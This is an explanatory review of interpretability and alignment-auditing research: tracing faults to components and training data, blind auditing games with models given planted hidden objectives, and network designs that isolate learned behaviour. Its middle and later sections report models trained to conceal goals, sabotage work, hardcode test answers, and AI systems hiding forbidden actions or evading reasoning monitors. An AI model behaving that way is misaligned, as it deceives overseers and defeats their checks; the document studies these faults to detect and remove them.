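Sharing can also connect faults that come from different training data. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code or on bad advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features that had become more active, then tested the effect of changing them. One, the "toxic persona" feature, responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the retrained models made such answers less common.

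This feature is only part of the explanation, because other persona features were also involved. But if bad medical advice and insecure code both act through it, an auditor who finds it active can't tell from that alone which of them the model was trained on.

Sharing helps with repair. OpenAI found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour could largely undo the misalignment, even when they were unrelated to the data that had caused it. But sharing can also make a repair cause a new error. Suppose a head adds 2 points to the score of a wrong medical answer that leads by 1, and 2 points to the score of a correct translation that leads by 1.5. Switching off the head fixes the medical answer, because the wrong one now trails by 1, but breaks the translation, because the correct one now trails by 0.5. Developers can find the new error only by testing tasks that the model already did correctly.

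### Where a fact is and where an edit works

A natural way to try to correct a false fact is to find the layer that stores it and edit that layer. Researchers often look for the layer with causal tracing, a form of patching. They take a prompt such as "Steve Jobs was the founder of", add noise to the name so that the model no longer answers "Apple", and restore the original activity one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings back the answer, that layer is a likely location for the fact.

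In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing where a model stores a fact shows which layer to edit. They traced many facts and edited each one at different layers. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing gave no sign of the fact. Success depended far more on the layer edited than on the tracing result for the particular fact. They also tried several other versions of the editing problem, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it, and tracing was related to success in only one of them.

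An edit to one layer can override information stored in another, because every layer adds to the same running total. If layer 5 adds 6 points to "Apple", an edit to layer 12 that adds 8 points to "Microsoft" will change the answer without changing what layer 5 stores. A successful edit therefore shows that a component can control the output, but not that it caused the original answer. The same caution applies to replacing training examples.

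Later evidence is somewhat more favourable to localisation. Guo, Syed and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2025), worked out the steps by which models look up facts and edited only the components that do the lookup. These edits held up better when the researchers changed the question format or tried to retrain the model on the old fact, and they had fewer side effects. Methods that chose components mainly by their effect on the output did less well. An edit in the wrong place may therefore pass an immediate test and still leave the old fact recoverable.

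*Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also cites a 2026 result by Chen and others that edits guided by tracing can rival fine-tuning. This would count against Hase's finding only if those edits worked better than the same edits made elsewhere in the model.

### When other components compensate

Ablation measures the output after the rest of the network has responded to the loss of a component, and that response can hide what the component normally contributes. "Interpretability in the Wild", which first mapped the IOI circuit, reports this effect in GPT-2 small. When the heads that copy the right name to the answer were switched off, other heads that normally did little took over much of the job.

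McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found a more general version in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). After they switched off one attention layer in a language model, a later one often increased its contribution to the answer, even though the model had never trained with parts missing. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. The repair was generally incomplete, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overshot the original effect.

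Some of the compensation for a removed attention head needs no backup component. Many models rescale the running total to a standard size before producing an answer. Suppose a head contributes 2 points to the right answer's lead and everything else contributes 9. If removing the head shrinks the total's size from 10 to 9.5, rescaling multiplies the other contributions by $10/9.5$, to about 9.5. The lead falls from 11 to 9.5 instead of 9, so the test understates the head's contribution by about a quarter. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling can restore up to 30 percent of a head's direct effect.

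An auditor can partly avoid this problem by measuring what a component adds directly to the answer, before other components respond. But developers usually want to know whether switching the component off will stop the error, and its direct contribution doesn't predict that.

Recent studies suggest that alternative routes are common even when nothing has been switched off. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through several paths. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) report in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* that *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that structurally different circuits can carry out the same mechanism.

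### Attempts to locate failures

Most of these methods grew out of studies of things models do well. Three studies from 2026 applied them to failures or biases.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave GPT-2 small 300 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, and it got 61 wrong. They searched the 24,576 features of a sparse autoencoder for any that were more active on the failures. The strongest, labelled "cryptographic keys", was about 56 times as active on failed prompts. This was because the model failed 42 of the 45 prompts about someone handing over "the keys", compared with 19 of the other 255.

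A plausible explanation was that the feature responded to house keys as if they were encryption keys and disrupted the choice of name. The researchers tested this in three ways.

- They switched the feature off. The model got 2 of the 45 prompts right, compared with 3 before.
- They predicted failures from the layer's raw activity. The predictions were as good as those from the 100 strongest features (0.929 and 0.927, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing).
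- They generated new sets of prompts from five random seeds. The model failed between 75 and 93 percent of the prompts about keys each time, but the "cryptographic keys" feature came top in only one of the five.

The audit corrected for the number of features tested, the step whose omission produced false positives in the dead salmon study. The correction didn't help because the correlation was real. Any feature that responds to the word "keys" will look like a cause of failure, and the next nine features on the list were almost as strongly correlated with it. The audit found the part of the input that triggers the error but not the component that produces it. It covered only indirect object identification (IOI), so it can't show whether "the keys" causes errors in other tasks.

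Yan and colleagues looked for sets of components instead of single ones. One of their prompts is "The technician told the customer that she". They measured the ratio between the probabilities of two continuations, "had completed the repair", where "she" is the technician, and "could pay with cash", where "she" is the customer. Then they copied in activity from the same prompt with "he" instead of "she" to see which components changed the ratio.

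In GPT2-small, patching two heads together often had a noticeably larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. Ranking heads one at a time can therefore select the wrong set, but testing every set is impractical. Even DistilGPT2, with only 72 attention heads, has more than 500 billion possible sets of ten. One method lets each component be partly patched, adjusts all the proportions by gradient descent, and gradually pushes each component to be either fully patched or not patched at all. On a gender-bias dataset with GPT2-medium, it was 229 times faster than adding the best component one at a time and nearly as effective.

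The method can use other measures, and the paper defines one for recalling facts. But each search maximises a single measure, without testing what else the chosen components do. In a shared network, a set selected for its effect on gender bias may also contain heads that the model needs to handle ordinary pronouns.

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, looked for this kind of damage, though within one domain. They studied models that answer questions about medical images and distinguished two failures. In one, a misleading sentence overrides what the image shows. For example, a chest X-ray has clear signs of pneumonia, but the accompanying text mentions no cough, and the model answers that there is no pneumonia. In the other, the relevant part of the image is hidden and the model gives a diagnosis anyway.

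To find out why models followed misleading text, the researchers patched in activity from a run without the misleading sentence, one layer at a time, and identified the layers where the text came to dominate. Within those layers they suppressed individual heads and selected only those whose removal reduced the error without much loss of accuracy on normal questions. Fewer than 1 percent of heads qualified. Suppressing them reduced how often models followed misleading text by up to 41 percentage points. A separate set of heads caused the unjustified diagnoses, and a similar intervention on that set raised the rate at which models declined to answer by 75 percent.

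This is the most encouraging of the three results, because two faults in one network had separable components and suppressing them did little harm to answers on other medical questions. Zhu and colleagues tested several models and several sets of medical questions. We don't yet know what the same heads do outside medicine, and a head that lets text override an image could be useful when the text is right. They also argue that removing one head's output doesn't cause the others to compensate. That is true within one layer, where the heads' outputs are added together, but later layers receive the changed total and can respond to it, as the work on self-repair found.

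### From a component back to its training data

Chen, Luo and Pan's "mechanistic data attribution" joins the component question to the training question by asking which training examples formed a given component. It starts from the influence function but makes two changes. A measure $f$ of how well the component does its job replaces the loss on an output, and the calculation uses only the component's own parameters, $\phi$:

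$$-\nabla_\phi L(z)^{T}\, H_\phi^{-1}\, \nabla_\phi f$$

A positive score means that giving training example $z$ more weight would strengthen the component.

The main test was on induction heads. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Potter". The researchers scored the data that four small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, saw around the time these heads form. They then retrained the models with the same settings and data order, either ignoring or repeating the highest-scoring examples, which made up at most 10 percent of the data. Ignoring these examples delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Ignoring or repeating random examples had almost no effect.

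Many of the top examples were repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and tables of data, and some were meaningless strings. These examples helped form a component that the model can use to repeat a name in an English story, even though they look irrelevant to that task. Data that strengthened one induction head also strengthened the others. The models' ability to use earlier text rose and fell with the strength of the heads, although the data may also have affected that ability in other ways.

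Chen, Luo and Pan also found a limit to how far such a component can be traced. The heads kept developing when the researchers masked a random 95 percent of the examples in the window, and models trained with and without the most influential examples eventually reached similar scores. Those examples mostly affected when the heads formed, not whether they did, so the heads' formation was heavily overdetermined. If a harmful component formed in the same way, deleting the most influential examples might only delay it.

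Induction heads are useful, and nobody has yet shown that the method can trace a fault in this way. A component that depends on a small, unusual dataset might be easier to trace than an induction head, because almost all text contains some repetition. The researchers ranked the data for models with 1 and 7 billion parameters but didn't retrain the models to check the ranking. The scores also leave out indirect effects. An induction head relies on an earlier head that keeps track of the previous word, but the induction head's scores don't include the data's effect on that earlier head.

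### A change of aim at Anthropic

Researchers behind much of this work hoped eventually to produce a complete account of a network, in which an auditor could look up any error. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that this was no longer its first priority. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

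One reason is that a complete account has proved difficult. The others concern Anthropic's current needs. AI models, including Anthropic's, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators have to find out why. Lindsey notes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which part of its situation led to the decision. A model's written reasoning is also becoming less useful for these investigations. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

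Tools that translate internal activity into text have made progress. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, which doesn't guarantee that a description is true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

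Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) described the team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Anthropic's team still studies how models think and generalise, and now lists finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour among its priorities.

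## Blind tests of auditors on models with planted faults

An audit of a real model is hard to grade, because nobody has a complete list of its faults. The auditor may have missed some, or given a convincing but wrong explanation of where one came from. Researchers avoid this problem with auditing games. One team trains a model to have a particular fault, and an auditor who doesn't know what the fault is tries to find it. The team can then compare the auditor's answer with the fault it planted.

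Finding a fault and explaining its origin are different tasks, and most of these games score only the finding.

### The first game and its automated players

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed this test design in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward and trained it not to reveal this when questioned. Four teams of people investigated the model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective.

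Marks and colleagues also used two methods to get information that the model left out of its replies as an assistant. They had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and they gave it plain text to continue, with no chat format. A model that has learned to leave information out of its assistant replies may still include it in other kinds of writing.

Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from about 20 to 99 percent. The teams also can't repeat the game, because they now know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes replacing the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat it many times without knowledge of earlier runs. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data solved the same game in 13 percent of runs. It tended to fixate on its early guesses.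 Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 percent.

If each run has a 13 percent chance of success, four independent runs would include at least one success about 43 percent of the time. If Anthropic combined more than four runs, some agents probably found the answer, but the combined report omitted it.

The interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. An agent won by uncovering the hidden goal. It did not have to trace the goal's origin, although searching the training data could also have revealed that. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents, which may have inflated the results.

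Anthropic also built an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model, and it found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. A person still has to read the many suspicious transcripts it produces. In a real audit of Claude Opus 4, the agent found that two copies of the model left talking to each other often drifted into expressions of spiritual bliss. This kind of search can therefore also find oddities that nobody planted, but we can't count the ones it missed.

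### Fifty-six models with known faults

AuditBench is a much larger test set. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation. Others appear only when a relevant topic comes up, such as a quiet preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations that show it or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, which makes 56 models in all. The stronger method penalised confessions directly, while the weaker one only supplied examples of answers that don't confess.

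The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After each run it wrote ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
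| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2 |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6 |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Transcripts from an automated tester, Petri | 30.9 |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools need no access to the network's internals, but they work well only when a second model writes a varied set of prompts for them. On its own, the agent didn't use plain-text continuation at all in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Steering models towards honesty did harm because they often falsely admitted to misconduct, and the agent followed up these admissions.

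How the researchers had planted the fault affected the agent's success at least as much as the tool it used. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, but in 22.2 percent on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training. Plain-text continuation, the best tool overall, reached 86.6 and 82.6 percent on the two groups trained on documents. Its average over all four equal-sized groups was 58.0 percent, which implies only about 31 percent on the models trained on conversations, so an auditor who tested it only on the models trained on documents would have greatly overestimated it.

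Tools that read the network's internals raised the average on the easiest group from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger secrecy training. They did help with some individual models. For a model biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 run of 16 with chat alone and in 8 with features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity into labelled parts. But with prompting tools, it found the bias in 15.

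The agent sometimes had useful evidence and still guessed wrong. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing the expected test answers into its program. The autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to make better use of a tool's evidence, so a current model would probably achieve higher rates than Haiku 4.5 did.

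The scoring doesn't reward finding natural faults. Llama had quirks before the researchers modified it, which they didn't remove, and an agent that found one of those but missed the planted behaviour would fail. The scoring is lenient about false accusations, since an agent gets ten guesses and nine can be wrong without penalty. No run earned credit for working out whether documents or conversations had taught the behaviour.

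### Telling faulty models from sound ones

Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, so the test can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a sound model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two benign models among its five. The other three had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, but not to hide it. An automated auditor ran about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman then had two hours to read the results and classify the models, the same job he does in Anthropic's real audits.

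Bowman got all five right. Random guessing would do that once in 32 tries, so the result is encouraging but not overwhelming. The automated auditor alone flagged only one saboteur. It almost always identified the sabotage in its notes on single conversations, but it left the sabotage out of its overall report, and the average scores barely moved. If 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 3, the overall average is 3.07, which looks like noise. Averages hide rare faults in a general model in the same way. Bowman found the saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations instead of relying on averages.

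The benign models were more erratic than Anthropic's released ones, which made them harder to tell from the subtler saboteurs. The automated scores alone would have been enough to tell those saboteurs from the released Sonnet 4.5. The game scored auditors on a yes-or-no judgement about each model and didn't require them to explain how the sabotage got there, though one model's output gave a hint. The researchers had removed the instruction to sabotage from the training examples, yet when given "The next time I'm deployed" to continue, this model wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this may be subliminal learning.

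### Comparing a model before and after training

An auditor who has a copy of the model from before the suspect training can look at what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this can reveal what the training was about, even on text that has nothing to do with it. They ran both versions of a model on 10,000 pieces of random web text and recorded the activity $h_j$ of a middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For each position $j$ they averaged the difference:

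$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_j^{\text{after}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x_i)\right]$$

Averaging mostly cancels whatever depends on the particular text $x_i$ and leaves a constant shift. The researchers interpreted this shift by translating it into the words it promotes, and by adding a multiple of it to the model's activity while the model answered ordinary requests. In a model that had learned false facts about baking, the shift promoted words such as "culinary", and adding it made the model answer a request for a joke about a barista with something like a cake recipe.

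They tested this on 33 models whose training was known. Most had learned false facts, and the others included models with emergent misalignment, models hiding a secret word, and one that had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. An agent running on GPT-5 saw the translated shifts and could ask the models five questions. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91 percent of the models. The best agent without the shifts, which could ask 50 questions, did so for 39 percent. The agent with the shifts was less successful at identifying details. Its answers earned one of the top two grades on a five-point scale for only 30 percent of models, compared with 1 percent for the agent that could only chat.

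The auditor's grades depended on describing the training itself, so this test comes closer than AuditBench to measuring whether an auditor can trace a fault to its origin. But the auditor knew which stage of training to examine, and that stage had one narrow purpose.

The traces depended on the narrowness of the fine-tuning data. Because every training example had the same subject, the model could lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. When the researchers undid the shift while the model ran, the model got worse at predicting its fine-tuning data. Two of the three models tested also got better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the shift was a form of overfitting. Mixing in one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts weakened the traces a lot. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2, the grade for naming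 the subject. Models trained on broad chat data showed few traces or none.

This may help explain why, in AuditBench, tools that read a model's internals helped only with models trained on documents. The documents all described the planted behaviour, while the example conversations used to train other models were mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. A general network trains on thousands of subjects at once, so its data is more mixed than in any of these experiments, and a constant shift seems unlikely to reveal much about a fault that arose during such training.

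Shone and Dunlap turned their comparison of the two versions' neurons into auditing methods that find planted behaviours from the parameters alone. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) aim to describe the change in parameters directly in words, which would help where the training data is private or too large to read.

### Traits planted in data that looks harmless

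Sometimes the auditor has the training data and still can't see what is wrong with it. If a trait is obvious in the documents, a language model that reads them can often point to the source. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) study the harder case, where the signal is faint and spread over the whole dataset. They use sets of responses from a teacher model with a planted trait and from a clean one. Their method, GradDiff, identifies the trait without any advance information about what it is.

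*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method called STIFLE with a similar purpose. It compares the updates that several datasets make to a model's parameters. If $\Delta_j$ is the update from dataset $j$ and $\bar\Delta$ is the average over $m$ datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

$$\tilde u = S^{-1}\bar\Delta, \qquad S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)^{T}$$

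The matrix $S$ measures how much the updates differ, and dividing by it shrinks the directions in which they differ. Suppose four datasets change a model along two directions, one for the trait and one for the subject matter. They move it by 1.1, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.9 along the trait and by 5, −1, 5 and −1 along the subject. The average update is 1 along the trait and 2 along the subject. The variances are 0.01 and 9, so after the division the trait component is 450 times as large as the subject component. The example assumes that nothing else in the datasets is as consistent as the trait.

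The developer then pushes the model further in the estimated direction. If the push is large enough, the model starts to mention the trait in answers to unrelated prompts. Pushing in the opposite direction removes the trait.

GradDiff and STIFLE work forwards from training to the trait it teaches, so they would be most useful for screening data before a model learns from it. An auditor tracing a known fault needs to work backwards from the fault to the training that caused it. Rosser and colleagues' experiments also use a clean counterpart of the planted data, which a developer investigating a natural fault usually doesn't have.

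### Turning internal activity into text

Several research groups have trained models to describe another model's internal activity in words. The decoder in *LatentQA* answers open-ended questions about that activity. AuditBench included a similar tool, called an activation oracle. With the oracle, the auditing agent found the bias against AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs, and it did better than with chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The oracle was one of the two best tools that read a model's internals, but the prompting tools did better.

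Such decoders learn from examples where researchers already know what the activity contains. The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built don't need such labels, because they learn from how accurately the activity can be rebuilt. The usual score is the share of variation that the rebuilt activity $\hat h$ captures, where $\bar h$ is the average activity:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

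The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions leave out a fifth to two-fifths of the variation. They also contain false details. For example, if a text mentions a royal dynasty, a description may name a king who never appears in it. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur over neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers read the descriptions for repeated themes.

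They tested the tool on the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. Agents with the tool found the root cause of the misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools. They didn't need the training data, which earlier agents had relied on. The agents were scored on finding the root cause, which is closer to the origin of the fault than a description of the behaviour. But an agent that never sees the data can't identify which examples taught the model its objective.

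The most relevant case for natural faults arose outside these tests. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation that mentioned vodka, the descriptions suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user's first language was Russian. It still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This led them to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language. A model trained on such pairs could well learn to infer a user's unstated first language from small cues.

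Here the tool produced a hypothesis about which components were involved in the fault, and an ordinary search of the data then found a likely source. The search was easier because the source was a mistake that someone could recognise on sight. Retraining without the faulty pairs would show whether they were the only cause.

### How far the scores carry over to natural faults

Planted faults usually come from one short, final round of training with a single purpose, whereas a natural fault in a shared network may date from pretraining and draw on data for many tasks. This difference affects some auditing methods more than others. Holding thousands of conversations with a model and reading the strangest ones doesn't depend on how the fault arose, so success with planted faults is reasonable evidence of how well this method finds natural faults of similar frequency. Methods that compare two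 versions of a model need a version without the fault, and if the fault dates from pretraining, there may be no such version that can also perform other tasks.

Concealment may bias the scores the other way. AuditBench's models were trained not to confess their faults, and most models with natural faults probably were not. Nobody taught Tülu 3 to hide its habit of answering in code, and anyone can see it by asking the right kind of question. Natural faults may therefore be easier to find than the hardest planted ones, though their origins are harder to explain.

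The largest gap is overdetermination, where a fault has several causes that could each produce it alone. In a game, the correct answer is usually a single item on the list of what was planted. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes two natural traits in Gemini, blackmail and date confusion, that each persisted after the deletion of the prompts that could produce them. An auditor who named those prompts would have been partly right, but a game with one correct answer cannot give partial credit.

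A more realistic test would plant the same fault through two unrelated datasets, early in training and among a lot of other data, and require the auditor to name both datasets. None of these games does that. To score the answers, the testers would have to retrain the model without each dataset in turn and then without both, because otherwise they wouldn't know whether either dataset alone was enough to cause the fault.

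## Networks built so that errors can be traced

Retraining a large model once for each suspect dataset takes too much computation for most audits. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by changing how the network learns. If only one removable part of the network learns from a dataset, switching that part off gives roughly the network that training without the dataset would have produced. An auditor can then test in a single experiment, which takes seconds, whether an error comes from that dataset and that part of the network.

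Most of these designs serve a purpose other than tracing errors, such as removing knowledge of dangerous viruses. Their inventors measured how cleanly a part could be removed and how much ability was lost or extra computing needed, but not how quickly an auditor could explain an unknown fault.

### Limiting what each example can change

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, changed only the part of training that computes the updates:

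1. The developers choose a category of data to isolate and reserve a region of the network for it.
2. The network processes every example with all its parts, as usual, and the training program computes the loss.
3. As the program works backwards through the network to compute the gradient, it multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the example's category. A 1 lets the gradient through and a 0 blocks it.
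4. The program updates the parameters. Those behind a 0 don't change in response to that example.
5. After training, the developers can delete the region.

In the shared-weight example, task A's correct answer is 1 and task B's is 3. The network answers $w$ for A and $w + m$ for B, and training adds a penalty of $0.1m^2$ on the extra parameter $m$. Ordinary training gives $w = 1.17$, and both answers are wrong by 0.17. If B's examples can change only $m$, training gives $w = 1$, so A's answer is exactly right and B's is wrong by 0.18. Deleting $m$ then leaves the same weight as training without B.

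In practice, labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to handle stories about trees and forests. When they labelled only some of those stories, routing the labelled ones to extra neurons and then deleting those neurons removed more of the ability than leaving the labelled stories out of training. The model's other abilities got worse in proportion to the amount of data routed.

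The researchers attribute the advantage to absorption. Once a region contains a useful feature, the network also uses it on related examples that nobody labelled, so training is less likely to build the feature elsewhere. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to a single number in the running total that all layers share. That number also came to promote "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Absorption helps with removal but makes tracing less certain, because a fault in the region may come from data that nobody assigned to it.

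In the largest test, researchers used a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on general web text. Biology was the worse affected only after the researchers had repaired the model with a little general training and then retrained it on two biology examples. The loss was then 0.18 higher than before deletion on biology text and 0.03 higher on general text. An auditor who had only deleted the neurons would have seen nearly all of the model's behaviour change, not just its handling of biology.

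### Training the network to work without the part

Later versions reduce this damage by running some of the training with the removable part switched off. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues did this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) with a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. At any given level of general ability, deleting that part removed more knowledge of biology than leaving the biology articles out of training did. Reaching the same general ability as an ordinary model took 5 or 6 percent more computation.

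They also measured leakage, which matters more for tracing. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories and left 20 percent of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the network meant for Spanish, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. This means that less than 1 percent of what could be learned from the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but all these models are very small, and two languages are probably easier to separate than biology and medicine.

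Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, come closest to making the comparison an auditor needs. Their network, called GRAM, has a large core and a small module for each special domain. They switched off the modules for some domains and compared the network with separate models trained without those domains' data. Their score was the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would have given the same loss.

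| Test on children's stories | Separately trained models | One GRAM model |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Special topics kept | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| One topic removed | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Switching off a module therefore predicted quite well the result of training without its topic, and one training run replaced five. The last row also shows that a model can do a lot without any data on a topic, since most of what a story requires is ordinary English. If a model can learn an error from general data alone, switching off the module will not remove it.

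GRAM had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, its results stayed close to those of the separately trained models. It also worked better than ordinary filtering when labels were missing, scoring 0.60 on removed domains with half the data unlabelled, compared with 0.85 for filtering (lower is better).

The separation is deliberately incomplete. In the 800-million-parameter version, half of the batches of specialised text could also update the core, so virology text may have caused a fault even if it persists with the virology module off. Roland and colleagues don't know how later stages such as reinforcement learning would affect the separation, and they ran each of the two largest sizes only once. The online summary of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* calls the research preliminary and notes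 that Anthropic has not applied it to production models.

### Isolating what a reward teaches

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies routing to reinforcement learning, the stage that GRAM leaves out. The researchers added two sets of neurons, one of them removable, to a frozen 8-billion-parameter model. They trained these neurons on Countdown-Code, the arithmetic task in which a model can tamper with the test. Answers that an automatic check flagged as cheating updated only the removable set, and all other answers updated both sets.

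With both sets on, the model cheated on up to 38 percent of prompts. With the removable set deleted, it almost never cheated, and the share of problems it solved without cheating was about 16 percentage points higher than before this training. When the researchers deleted a set without first routing anything to it, the model still cheated about 22 percent of the time, so the routing had concentrated the cheating in the removable set.

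Deleting the neurons may also remove part of the skill that the training was for, because honest answers update both sets. Penalising the flagged answers often gave better performance on the task. In a supervised fine-tuning test with a 32-billion-parameter model, the routed model never cheated, even when the prompt told it to, but the researchers trained only one model for each method. They also found only weak evidence of absorption. In their toy tasks, the size of the gradients didn't clearly differ between the two sets of neurons, whereas it had for Shilov and colleagues.

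### Parts trained apart

A stricter approach is to train the parts separately. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) started from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public text. Each owner of a private dataset copies some of that model's layers, freezes everything else, and trains the copy alongside the frozen original. The copies then become experts in a mixture-of-experts model, and a router chooses among them.

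Each owner's data trains only that owner's expert, so removing the expert removes the data's influence without retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on other tasks. For an auditor, removing an expert is nearly as good as the retraining test. Like that test, it can miss a source of an error when other data would have caused the same error anyway.

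Whether this design lowers scores depends on the model it is compared with. A version with four experts averaged 47.8 points over 24 tasks with some extra training of the router on public text, and 46.7 without it. A model trained jointly with the same amount of computing, and therefore on half the data, scored 46.3. One trained jointly on all the data, with twice the computing, scored 51.5.

The design also doesn't help trace errors in a large part of the model. Every expert depends on the original model, which was trained on a trillion tokens of public text, and a fault from that text is as hard to trace as in any other network. Because the experts' outputs are combined, two experts could also produce an error together that neither produces alone.

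### Whether ordinary experts divide by topic

Many large models already use a mixture of experts for speed. Each token directly updates only the experts that the router chose for it and the parts that all tokens share. A log of the router's choices would therefore show which text trained which expert. This would help an auditor only if the experts divide the data in a useful way, and the evidence on that is mixed.

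*RouterInterp* (2026) cites a 2024 test of the model Mixtral, in which routing followed syntax more closely than topic. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that experts do narrow jobs, some of which match a domain. One expert specialises in patent and legal citations, while another handles words such as "and", "or" and "that". The second expert learns from text on every subject, so a log of its training data would rule out almost none of that text as the source of an error. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that different domains use largely different neurons inside the experts they share.

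Training can encourage experts to divide the work more usefully. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) restricted all the tokens in a document to experts from one pool, such as 32 of the 128 available, though different documents could have different pools. Groups of experts came to specialise in subjects such as mathematics and code, even though nobody had labelled the documents by subject.

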